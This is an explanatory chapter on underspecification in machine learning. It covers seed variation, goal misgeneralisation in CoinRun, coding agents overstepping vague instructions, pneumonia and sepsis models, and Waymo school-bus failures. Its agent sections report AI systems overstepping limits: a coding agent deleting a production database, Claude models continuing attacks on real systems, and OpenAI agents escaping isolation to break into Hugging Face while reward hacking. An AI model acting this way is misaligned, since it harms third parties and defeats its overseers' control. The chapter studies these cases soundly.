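The best evidence that increasing model size makes training runs more alike comes from language models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. These probabilities first became more similar and then diverged. Later in training, they became similar again for larger models but never did for the smallest. The models agreed less about rare words than about common ones, and less about words that carry the content of a sentence than about words such as "the" and "of".

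Models with similar average scores can still disagree on individual answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was consistent across seeds, apart from two runs of the largest model that became unstable during training. But agreement between runs on individual answers was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If each question had four equally popular answers, two models at that level would give the same answer 62.5% of the time.

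Larger models show a similar pattern. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three pretraining runs of a 3-billion-weight model. Their average scores on a range of tasks were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, but their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. The study was evaluating an extra stage of training, which appeared to change the grammar score by anywhere from -0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed.

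Fine-tuning can be less stable than pretraining. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) of the Greek company Sophea AI adapted models with 21 to 36 billion weights to reason in Greek. They spent weeks building new training datasets because accuracy would not improve. Then they retrained one version with three random seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or the method.

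To detect a true difference Δ between two versions with 90% power, they calculated that each version needs about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28)σ/Δ)²

runs. With their σ of 4.4 points, that is about 11 runs for their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. They could not afford either.

This case differs partly from underspecification, because the bad run scored poorly on the ordinary test and a developer would have rejected it. Some of the drop in score came from formatting. In the low-scoring run, 41% of the answers lacked the required final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. All three runs reasoned in Greek, as the researchers had intended, so the seed affected some behaviours but not others.

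None of these language-model experiments closely matches the speech study, in which runs performed equally well on familiar data but differently on new data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that researchers rarely compare several seeds because fine-tuning large models is expensive. Researchers also tend to test a model's performance under shift on a single dataset, which *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2026) criticises as potentially misleading. The 100 BERT models of 2020 illustrate the danger, since their accuracy on one stress test was a poor guide to their accuracy on another.

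## Incomplete goals and instructions in AI agents

When an image classifier mistakes a meadow for a cow, it produces one wrong label, which doesn't affect how it labels the next picture. An agent, such as a program that plays a game or manages a company's servers, takes an action, receives the result and then acts again. If it starts with a wrong guess about what people want, it can take dozens of actions based on that guess. Each action may be competent, and some may be impossible to undo.

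The ambiguity can arise during training, when two goals earn the same reward, or during use, when an instruction leaves out something the user cares about.

### Two goals with the same reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, and training makes those that lead to reward more likely. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to train an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. It trained on 100,000 automatically generated levels, too varied for it to succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. In all of them, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

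At least two policies fit this training perfectly. One is to go to the coin, and the other is to go right. If R is the reward for touching the coin and R′ is an imaginary reward for reaching the right-hand end, then

R = R′ on every training level.

The coin and the right-hand end correspond to x₁ and x₂ in the two-weight example, and both policies belong to the near-optimal set.

The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in a new environment the agent keeps its skills but acts as if it had a different goal from the intended one. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. An agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can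 use its skills to bring about much worse outcomes than an incapable agent could cause by accident.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, which looks like partial success. But a crude program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. With so many levels, chance cannot explain the gap of 3.63 points, but better dodging can. In one level the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in plain view behind it. (Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, so their rates are not comparable with these.)

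Armstrong and colleagues also promote a proprietary method. It produced two candidate goals from pictures of the new levels, and a person could then choose the right one. An agent trained on the chosen goal got the coin in 71.70% of levels, and one that pursued both candidates at once got it in 65.42%. The comparison with the standard agent is not quite fair, because the new agent had also trained on levels with moved coins. The result does show that little information is needed to distinguish the two goals, since the person only had to choose between two pictures.

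### How much variation is enough

The designer can supply the same information by varying the coin's position during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and that more randomisation helped further. A rough calculation shows how weak this signal was. If an agent that always goes right misses the coin in 44.5% of the altered levels, as the crude program did, it loses only

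0.02 × 0.445 = 0.0089,

or about 0.9% of the available reward. A designer who looked only at the average score might overlook a loss that small, but it was enough to change what the agent learned.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another team spread the coins over only the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the resulting agent could still cope with coins anywhere.

Agents in a different game needed much more variation in training. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained new agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents continued to use location as a clue until the region was quite large. A designer therefore cannot assume that the amount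 of variation that works for one task will be enough for another.

Retraining would not have exposed the problem in either game, because the agents behaved the same way with every random seed. As with the digit-reading networks, the pipeline's inductive bias favoured one solution. Langosco and colleagues explicitly describe the reward as underspecified, so the agent would behave as the designer intended only if that bias happened to favour the intended behaviour.

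Identifying which wrong goal an agent has learned also requires care. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the end wall instead of simply going right. To test this, the researchers made the wall passable, and the agent went straight through it in all 114 cases. Yet the agent's critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. The agent's movements and the critic's estimates followed different rules, and the coin had no clear effect on either.

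### What models fill in when a prompt is silent

Yang and colleagues tested how well language models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, and the researchers checked how often the answers also met the other ten.

In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did best on formatting requirements, such as opening with a summary (70.7%), and worst on requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather (22.9%). Developers are also most likely to miss these conditional requirements when they try out a prompt on a few examples.

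The 41.1% figure is only a rough guide to how well models guess unstated requirements. It depends on which requirements are on the list. The researchers kept any that at least one of three annotators thought important, so some of the failures may be omissions that many developers would not mind. The figure also depends on the model. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, guessed 44.7% of the requirements, about a fifth more than Meta's Llama 3.3. Newer models may well do better.

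The instability of a model's guesses about unstated requirements matters more to a developer. Accuracy on these requirements varied with the rest of the prompt by a standard deviation of 8.9%, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. Across several versions of GPT-4o and Llama, 5.9% of unstated requirements also lost more than 20% in accuracy after a model update, nearly twice the proportion for stated ones.

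Stating every requirement in a prompt can cause other errors, because models follow long lists less reliably. When a prompt contained a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19 requirements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 85.0%, so its average answer broke almost three of them. Yang and colleagues got better results by searching for the requirements that a given model needs to be told and leaving out the rest. Developers seem to be poor at making this selection themselves, since the models would have met 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing prompts even if the prompts had omitted them.

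More capable models will still need this information. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) argues that people tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, even when someone else could reasonably read the request in several ways. An assistant may be able to carry out every reading and still have no way of knowing which one the user meant.

### Coding agents that act on a guess

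Vague instructions can do more damage with coding agents than with chatbots, because a user can discard a chatbot's disappointing answer, while an agent can run commands on live systems. In 2026, an agent working for the company PocketOS reportedly had a task in a staging environment, a copy of a system that engineers use for testing. The agent deleted the company's production database and backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that depended on them. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the deletion to an instruction that did not confine the agent to staging, though the paper relies on published reports and not on its own investigation.

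To study the problem in a controlled setting, the researchers built 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or rolling back a software release. They worded each task in 32 ways, for 2,208 prompts in total. The wordings differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the object, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect shared systems. For each task, the environment and the correct action stayed the same, so any change in behaviour came from the wording. None of the prompts was malicious, and the agents ran without asking a person to approve each command.

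An automatic check then compared the system before and after each run. It counted a run as overstepping if the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the task required. The table gives percentages of all runs. Each agent combines a language model with a harness, the software that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results.

| Harness and model | Acted | Overstepped | Asked a question |
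|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4 | 27.0 | 44.5 |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7 | 27.9 | 38.3 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1 | 32.6 | 31.8 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0 | 46.3 | 1.7 |

The agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives this range as a share of all runs. DeepSeek-v4 had the most successes and the most oversteps because it nearly always acted. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would have ranked it first.

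Vagueness about the object reduced correctness the most. When the prompt named the object exactly, 67.9% of the runs with an action were fully correct. When it used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", only 8.6% were. That low figure reveals little about the models' skill, since only luck or a hint elsewhere could make the choice correct. How often the agents acted despite the vagueness is more informative. They acted in 70.9% of runs with an exactly named object and in 59.5% of runs with the vaguest descriptions. The risk of damage made almost no difference, as they acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would spread.

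About a third of the runs in which an agent acted on an exactly named object still went wrong, so vague descriptions do not account for every overstep. In some of these runs the prompt was unclear about the action itself, but others may reflect ordinary incompetence. The rate of oversteps also varied with the type of system. Agents did more than necessary in 14.4% of runs on tasks such as managing lists of issues, and in 77.2% of runs on tasks that changed infrastructure settings, where one edit can affect everything that shares those settings.

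These agents used fairly small models, and most companies would require approval for at least some of the commands. Ji and colleagues therefore present the results as a stress test of unsupervised operation, not a forecast of accident rates.

An agent can respond to the same ambiguity differently from one run to the next. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes agents that followed different reasonable strategies on repeated attempts at a task, although the evaluators accepted only some of those strategies. When the researchers clarified the instructions beforehand, more tasks went from unreliable to reliable than the other way round. Part of that gain may be limited to testing, because the new instructions also revealed what the evaluators would check.

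### When agents ask

Agents can ask users to clarify an unclear request, but the table shows that some do so much more often than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in about two out of five runs under either harness, while DeepSeek-v4 almost never asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, where it tended to stop after an analysis or a trial run without asking the user a question. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit tool, but they did not test this.

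The agents asked more often as the description of the object became vaguer. They did not consistently ask more when the intended action became vaguer, and the risk of damage made little difference. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unspecified object gives the agent something definite to ask, such as which of three branches to delete. A warning that the system is in live use does not point to a particular missing fact.

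When instructions are incomplete, an agent can also state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies agents that write research reports, distinguishes this from asking a question and from failing to notice the gap. Stating an assumption suits a report because a reader who disagrees with it can ask for another version. It is much less useful when the agent has already deleted something based on that assumption.

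Developers can train agents to ask more questions, but a high rate of asking is the wrong target because an agent that asked about every request would score 100% and be tiresome to use. *CLEAT* (2026) therefore reports two measures for its training method. The agent asked a question on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it correctly judged whether a question was needed on 83.95% of vague and complete instructions combined. If the two kinds were equally common, it would have asked needlessly on about 18% of the complete ones. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed considerably in how well they judged when a question was needed.

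These results may not fully apply to real users. Ji and colleagues made their vague prompts by mechanically replacing phrases, and *AM-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark for agents, used a language model to help write its incomplete tasks. Real users leave out what they take for granted, and those gaps may be harder for an agent to notice than a phrase that could obviously refer to several objects.

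### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026 two AI companies disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during tests of hacking ability. The investigators' findings point mainly to agents pursuing a proxy for their reward and to people setting up the test environment wrongly, rather than to ambiguous instructions.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had gained access to real systems, belonging to three organisations. The models had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional network. According to their prompt, they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concludes that the incidents were closer to "a harness and operational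 failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment.

The faulty environment was the main cause on this account, but the instruction was also incomplete. It set no limits on where the models could look, and Anthropic thinks a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have kept them off the internet. This is plausible, but it is a judgement made after the event rather than an experimental result. The false statement about internet access probably misled the models more than anything the prompt left out.

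Neither fault explains all of the behaviour. In all four runs that involved Claude Opus 4.7, the model eventually identified the target as real in its written reasoning, but the attack continued. In another incident, a newer research model stopped after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from this difference, because the incidents were not a controlled comparison and the models faced different situations.

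In the other case, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies reward hacking (earning a reward in an unintended way) as "a primary driver". The agents were looking for ready-made solutions to their test tasks, many of which may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

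Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reached a similar view. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their finding that the agents quickly developed a way to cheat and then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. This suggests that the agents were pursuing a proxy for reward. Unclear instructions are a poor explanation, at least for the agent that noted in its recorded reasoning that its task did not extend to Hugging Face.

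If a task has no honest solution, an honest agent earns nothing, while one that cheats successfully earns the full reward. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that went for the coin would have earned just as much as one that went right. OpenAI found that attempts at complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training reinforced them. The nearest equivalent in image classifiers is a structural conflict, in which the best score requires the wrong behaviour.

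The case resembles CoinRun in one respect, which is that behaviour rewarded in training continued where it earned nothing. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed but kept working to satisfy a further check that OpenAI's scoring program did not make. Showing that underspecification was responsible, however, would require comparison with an equally rewarded model that behaved differently, and OpenAI reports no such comparison. It does report that the model's tendency to break into systems can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and harness of the public ChatGPT service. Since both changed together, the result does not separate the effect of clearer instructions from that of the harness.

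According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to determine whether particular training runs caused such misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned fix would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. OpenAI is expanding its use of training rewards for agents that identify a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely.

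## Failures in medicine and driving

Investigations of failures in hospitals and on roads, like OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in, usually don't establish whether an equally accurate model from the same pipeline could have avoided the failure. An investigator could find out by using the retraining method of the 2020 experiments and testing the retrained models on the inputs where the original system failed. If some of them handle those inputs correctly, the pipeline was underspecified, and the users happened to get a model that didn't.

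If all the retrained models fail, the cause may be a structural conflict, or the data may lack something every run needs. The failure can also come from the engineering of the surrounding system or from the people who were supposed to supervise it. If nobody has retrained the system, underspecification is a possible but unproven cause, though other evidence can make a different explanation more likely.

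### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, came closest to running this test. They simulated a screening task using 158,323 old chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A standard image network trained on pooled X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out patients from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

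The held-out score was high largely because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays carried the label "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. AUC depends on how a model ranks pairs of patients, one sick and one healthy. In about 73% of such pairs, the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, so a rule that always ranks Mount Sinai higher gets them right without looking at the lungs. In another 25%, both patients come from the same hospital and the rule has to guess. Its AUC is therefore about

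0.73 + 0.25/2 ≈ 0.86,

and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

The team trained a similar network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each of the two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Removing the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

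The pooled detector's AUC was much lower within each hospital, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. Networks trained on each hospital alone scored about the same (0.802 and 0.750). Pooling the data had raised the overall AUC without making the network better at separating sick from healthy patients at either hospital.

Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by retraining the network on five sets of 20,000 patients. Each set had half its patients from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and 5% had pneumonia overall, so the sets differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out patients and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on held-out patients but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had 39 cases of pneumonia, so some of the drop from 0.732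 to 0.641 could be due to chance, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too large for that.

This is good evidence of a structural conflict. If networks can reach an AUC of only about 0.74 from the lungs alone, no network that ignores the hospital can get near 0.899, and retraining with new seeds would only produce more networks that detect the hospital.

The conflict does not explain the whole drop, because networks trained at one hospital also did worse at the other large one, even though telling the two apart could not have helped them in training. The Mount Sinai network's AUC fell from 0.802 to 0.717 at NIH, and the NIH network's fell from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Underspecification may have contributed, but the team did not compare seeds, and there are other explanations. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department.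 Mount Sinai's labels also counted pneumonia as present when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

The same fault appeared later when researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that such models lost half of their predictive performance at new hospitals. Models trained on data from a single region also did badly elsewhere, although the researchers had expected such data to contain fewer misleading clues.

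### Sepsis warnings

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, and quick treatment saves lives. Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems in the US, provides a model that uses those records to warn staff about patients at risk of sepsis. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), version 1 was a penalised regression with static coefficients. Like the genetic risk scores, it was a weighted sum, and it used the same weights in every hospital.

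When outside researchers tested the sepsis model, its results varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. At a hospital at the bottom of that range, the warnings would have had no value, and relying on them could have put patients at risk. These figures measure how well the model predicted sepsis and don't show how many patients were harmed.

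Every hospital used the same model with the same fixed weights, so random variation in training cannot explain why its performance differed between them. The hospitals had different patients and record-keeping, and the evaluations differed too. Some researchers score each patient once, by the highest risk the model ever assigned, while others score every prediction separately, which can give quite different results for the same model. Another set of weights, equally accurate on Epic's own data, might still have worked in more hospitals. The 1,000 genetic risk scores show that this can happen with a weighted sum. External validation cannot test this possibility for Epic's model because it examines a finished model without retraining it.

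Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees and is trained on data from the hospital that will use it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Training on local data could explain the improvement, but so could the new type of model or the specific modern definition of sepsis that Epic adopted for training.

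Version 2 still performed quite differently from one institution to another, and most of its warnings were false alarms or close to it: the study describes a low positive predictive value (the share of warnings that are right) and a heavy burden of alerts. That is not necessarily a sign of fragility. Suppose 5% of patients develop sepsis, and a model warns about 80% of them and about 15% of everyone else. The share of its warnings that are right is then

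0.04 / (0.04 + 0.1425) = 22%,

even if it works exactly as well as it did in testing. The study also notes that health systems commonly adopt such tools without checking them on their own patients. That is a failure of oversight, and it would leave a hospital with an AUC of 0.47 unaware of it.

### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, and Thailand has a national programme that photographs patients' eyes to catch the damage early. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested an algorithm on 25,326 photographs from that programme, all of them "gradable", meaning clear enough to assess. The algorithm missed fewer cases than the human graders but raised slightly more false alarms.

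A clinic has to deal with every photograph its nurses take, including the poor ones. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that were using the system. They describe several social and environmental factors that affected the system's performance and the nurses' work.

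Where poor photographs were the problem, the evidence favours missing data and working conditions over underspecification, because retraining a model with a different random seed cannot restore detail that a photograph lacks. Underspecification could still affect results on clear photographs. In the laboratory, retrained retinal models differed in calibration on an unfamiliar type of camera, and the same could happen with a new clinic's equipment, but nobody has reported repeating that comparison with the clinics' photographs.

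The difficulties of 2020 did not last. In a later trial in the Thai screening programme, a deep learning system graded patients' photographs on the spot. Its positive results were correct 79% of the time, compared with 76% for the retina specialists who checked them.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself using a system still under development, with an operator at the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk, and according to Smart Cities Dive's summary of the investigation, Uber had not programmed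 the system to react to jaywalkers.

The car's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her correctly or predicted her path, according to an NTSB finding quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News. Its label for her kept changing, for example from "vehicle" to "other". According to *Blind Spot*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, each new label reset the tracking. A system needs at least two positions of the same object to estimate its direction. Because this one discarded the earlier positions whenever the label changed, it repeatedly treated a woman walking into the car's lane as a new, stationary object. With 1.5 seconds left, it planned to steer around her as if she were standing still.

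It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was going at 40 miles an hour, or about 18 metres a second. A car braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs

18² / (2 × 7) ≈ 23 metres

to stop from that speed. It covers 100 metres in 5.6 seconds but only about 21 in 1.2 seconds, so the delay used up nearly all the room. Even then the car did not brake hard. Uber had disabled its emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically, and the car only began to slow gradually. The operator was looking at her phone.

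Another training run might have produced an equally accurate classifier that settled on "pedestrian" early enough to avoid the crash, but nobody has reported trying this. There is stronger evidence that the system around the classifier contributed to the crash. Classifiers often change the label they give an unusual object, and this would have been much less dangerous if the tracker had kept the object's path when the label changed. Even a steadier label might not have prevented the crash, because the system did not account for pedestrians crossing there.

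Human oversight failed as well. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Uber later changed the software extensively and told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. If so, the crash was avoidable with the information the sensors supplied. But this is Uber's own claim about a redesigned system, and it is little evidence of what retraining the old one would have done.

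### Driverless taxis and school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around it while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, describes the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). It opened an inquiry that October after seeing a media report. Waymo's system had already driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025.

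NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The taxis have long had a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. After that change, the software could classify a taxi that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, causing the taxi to drive on. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to this fault. In November it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over getting out of its way.

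This is the driving evidence that comes closest to answering the attribution question. If Waymo is right, the previous release had the same feature but did not drive past school buses in this way. Waymo had judged both releases good enough to put into service, and they behaved differently in a situation that its checks apparently did not cover. In that respect they resemble two members of F*. But the releases differed by a deliberate change, not an arbitrary detail of training, and the recall report gives no scores showing that they were otherwise equally good. The repair also adjusted the priority between two aims. The evidence therefore supports an engineering fault caused by the interaction of two parts that each had a sensible purpose.

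Taxis went on passing school buses after the update, so that fault was not the whole problem. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 violations by late January. One of them had a different immediate cause. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), on 12 January 2026 a Waymo taxi was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

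The assistant's mistake explains why the taxi moved, but not why it needed to ask for help. Its training data may not have covered all of the school buses' light patterns. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin, for *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, that it had worked with the district to collect data on those patterns, which it would have less reason to do if its training data already included them all.

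NHTSA has since opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that "a majority of incidents" happened after the date of the remedy. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging but not conclusive, because police can issue one only if somebody records the violation. When NHTSA opened the inquiry, it had not reported what caused the later incidents, so underspecification remains a possible cause.

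The only injury in these reports came from a separate event in January 2026, when a Waymo taxi struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo says the taxi braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before contact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. NHTSA is examining whether the taxi drove suitably for a school zone at drop-off time. If it did, the collision was not a failure of the model, unlike the school-bus violations, which were failures even though nobody was hurt.

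### Why these failures go unnoticed

Waymo's 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, during which its vehicles drove roughly 14 million miles. That is about one citation for every 1.2 million miles, and an ordinary average over all driving would barely register it. Even a test devoted to school buses could miss a fault this rare. If a taxi wrongly drives on at a share p of its bus stops, the probability of seeing no violation in n independent stops is

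(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the probability p of a violation at each stop is 1 in 1,000, a test with 200 staged stops would show no violations 82% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the developer would need about 3/p stops, or 3,000. Waymo says that its taxis encounter school buses thousands of times a week, so the fleet can have as many encounters in days as a developer could stage on a test track in months.

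Someone still has to look for these failures. Austin's bus drivers had not reported any of the violations. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district found them only after the news from Atlanta prompted it to review recordings from its bus cameras. A district without such cameras could have had just as many violations and recorded none.

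An overall score can also hide failures that are common at one site. The pooled pneumonia detector's AUC of 0.931 was higher than its AUC at either of the two hospitals in the test, so the overall figure overstated its performance at both. Departments within a single hospital can differ too. Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards used X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and the computer system stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. A network could tell the two departments apart with no errors, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). Zech and colleagues noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand.

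For vehicles, the equivalent of a single site is often an unusual road condition. In May 2026, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) recorded that Waymo's taxis might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads. In July, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covered taxis driving at speed through freeway construction zones. A fleet's excellent record on dry, open roads can be weak evidence of how it will handle either situation.

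Users could not rely on the pneumonia detectors to be less confident where they were less reliable. Zech and colleagues compared predicted risks with actual rates of disease, which should rise together with a slope of 1. For the network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at NIH, the slope was 0.047, so patients with much higher predicted risks were hardly more likely to have pneumonia. For the network trained at NIH and tested at Mount Sinai, it was 10.4, so the network greatly understated the differences in risk between patients.

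Waymo's faulty release had a similar weakness. When the software classifies a taxi as blocking a bus, it has no obvious trigger for requesting help. The taxi on 12 January did send a request, but it received the wrong answer, so flagging uncertainty prevents an accident only if the person who responds judges the situation correctly.

In medicine, the most dangerous error often produces no signal. When a sepsis model wrongly rates a patient as low risk, no warning prompts staff to check the result. They discover the mistake only if someone diagnoses the patient by other means and then looks back at the score. By then, treatment may be hours late, and each hour of delay is associated with a 4% increase in mortality.

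## Whether attacks and accidents have the same cause

The sepsis models and the taxis failed without anyone trying to fool them. An attacker can also make an image classifier fail on purpose, by changing a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. To make one, the attacker uses the same method as training but keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels a little at a time, in whichever direction raises the loss.

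If attacks and accidents result from the same weakness, the large body of research on attacks should also make the models used in clinics and cars safer. Otherwise, a model could resist every known attack and still fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

### One region of errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that attacks and accidents are closely related. Every possible picture can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value, and the pictures that a classifier gets wrong form a region E of that space. An attacker starts from a correctly classified picture and looks for the nearest point in E. Random noise, like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light, moves the picture in an arbitrary direction and only sometimes lands it in E.

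Suppose the boundary of E is flat and lies at a distance d from the picture. The noise adds an independent random amount to each pixel value, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across it, and that part also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The error rate in noise is therefore

μ = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(z) is again the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z. Solving for the distance gives

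d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

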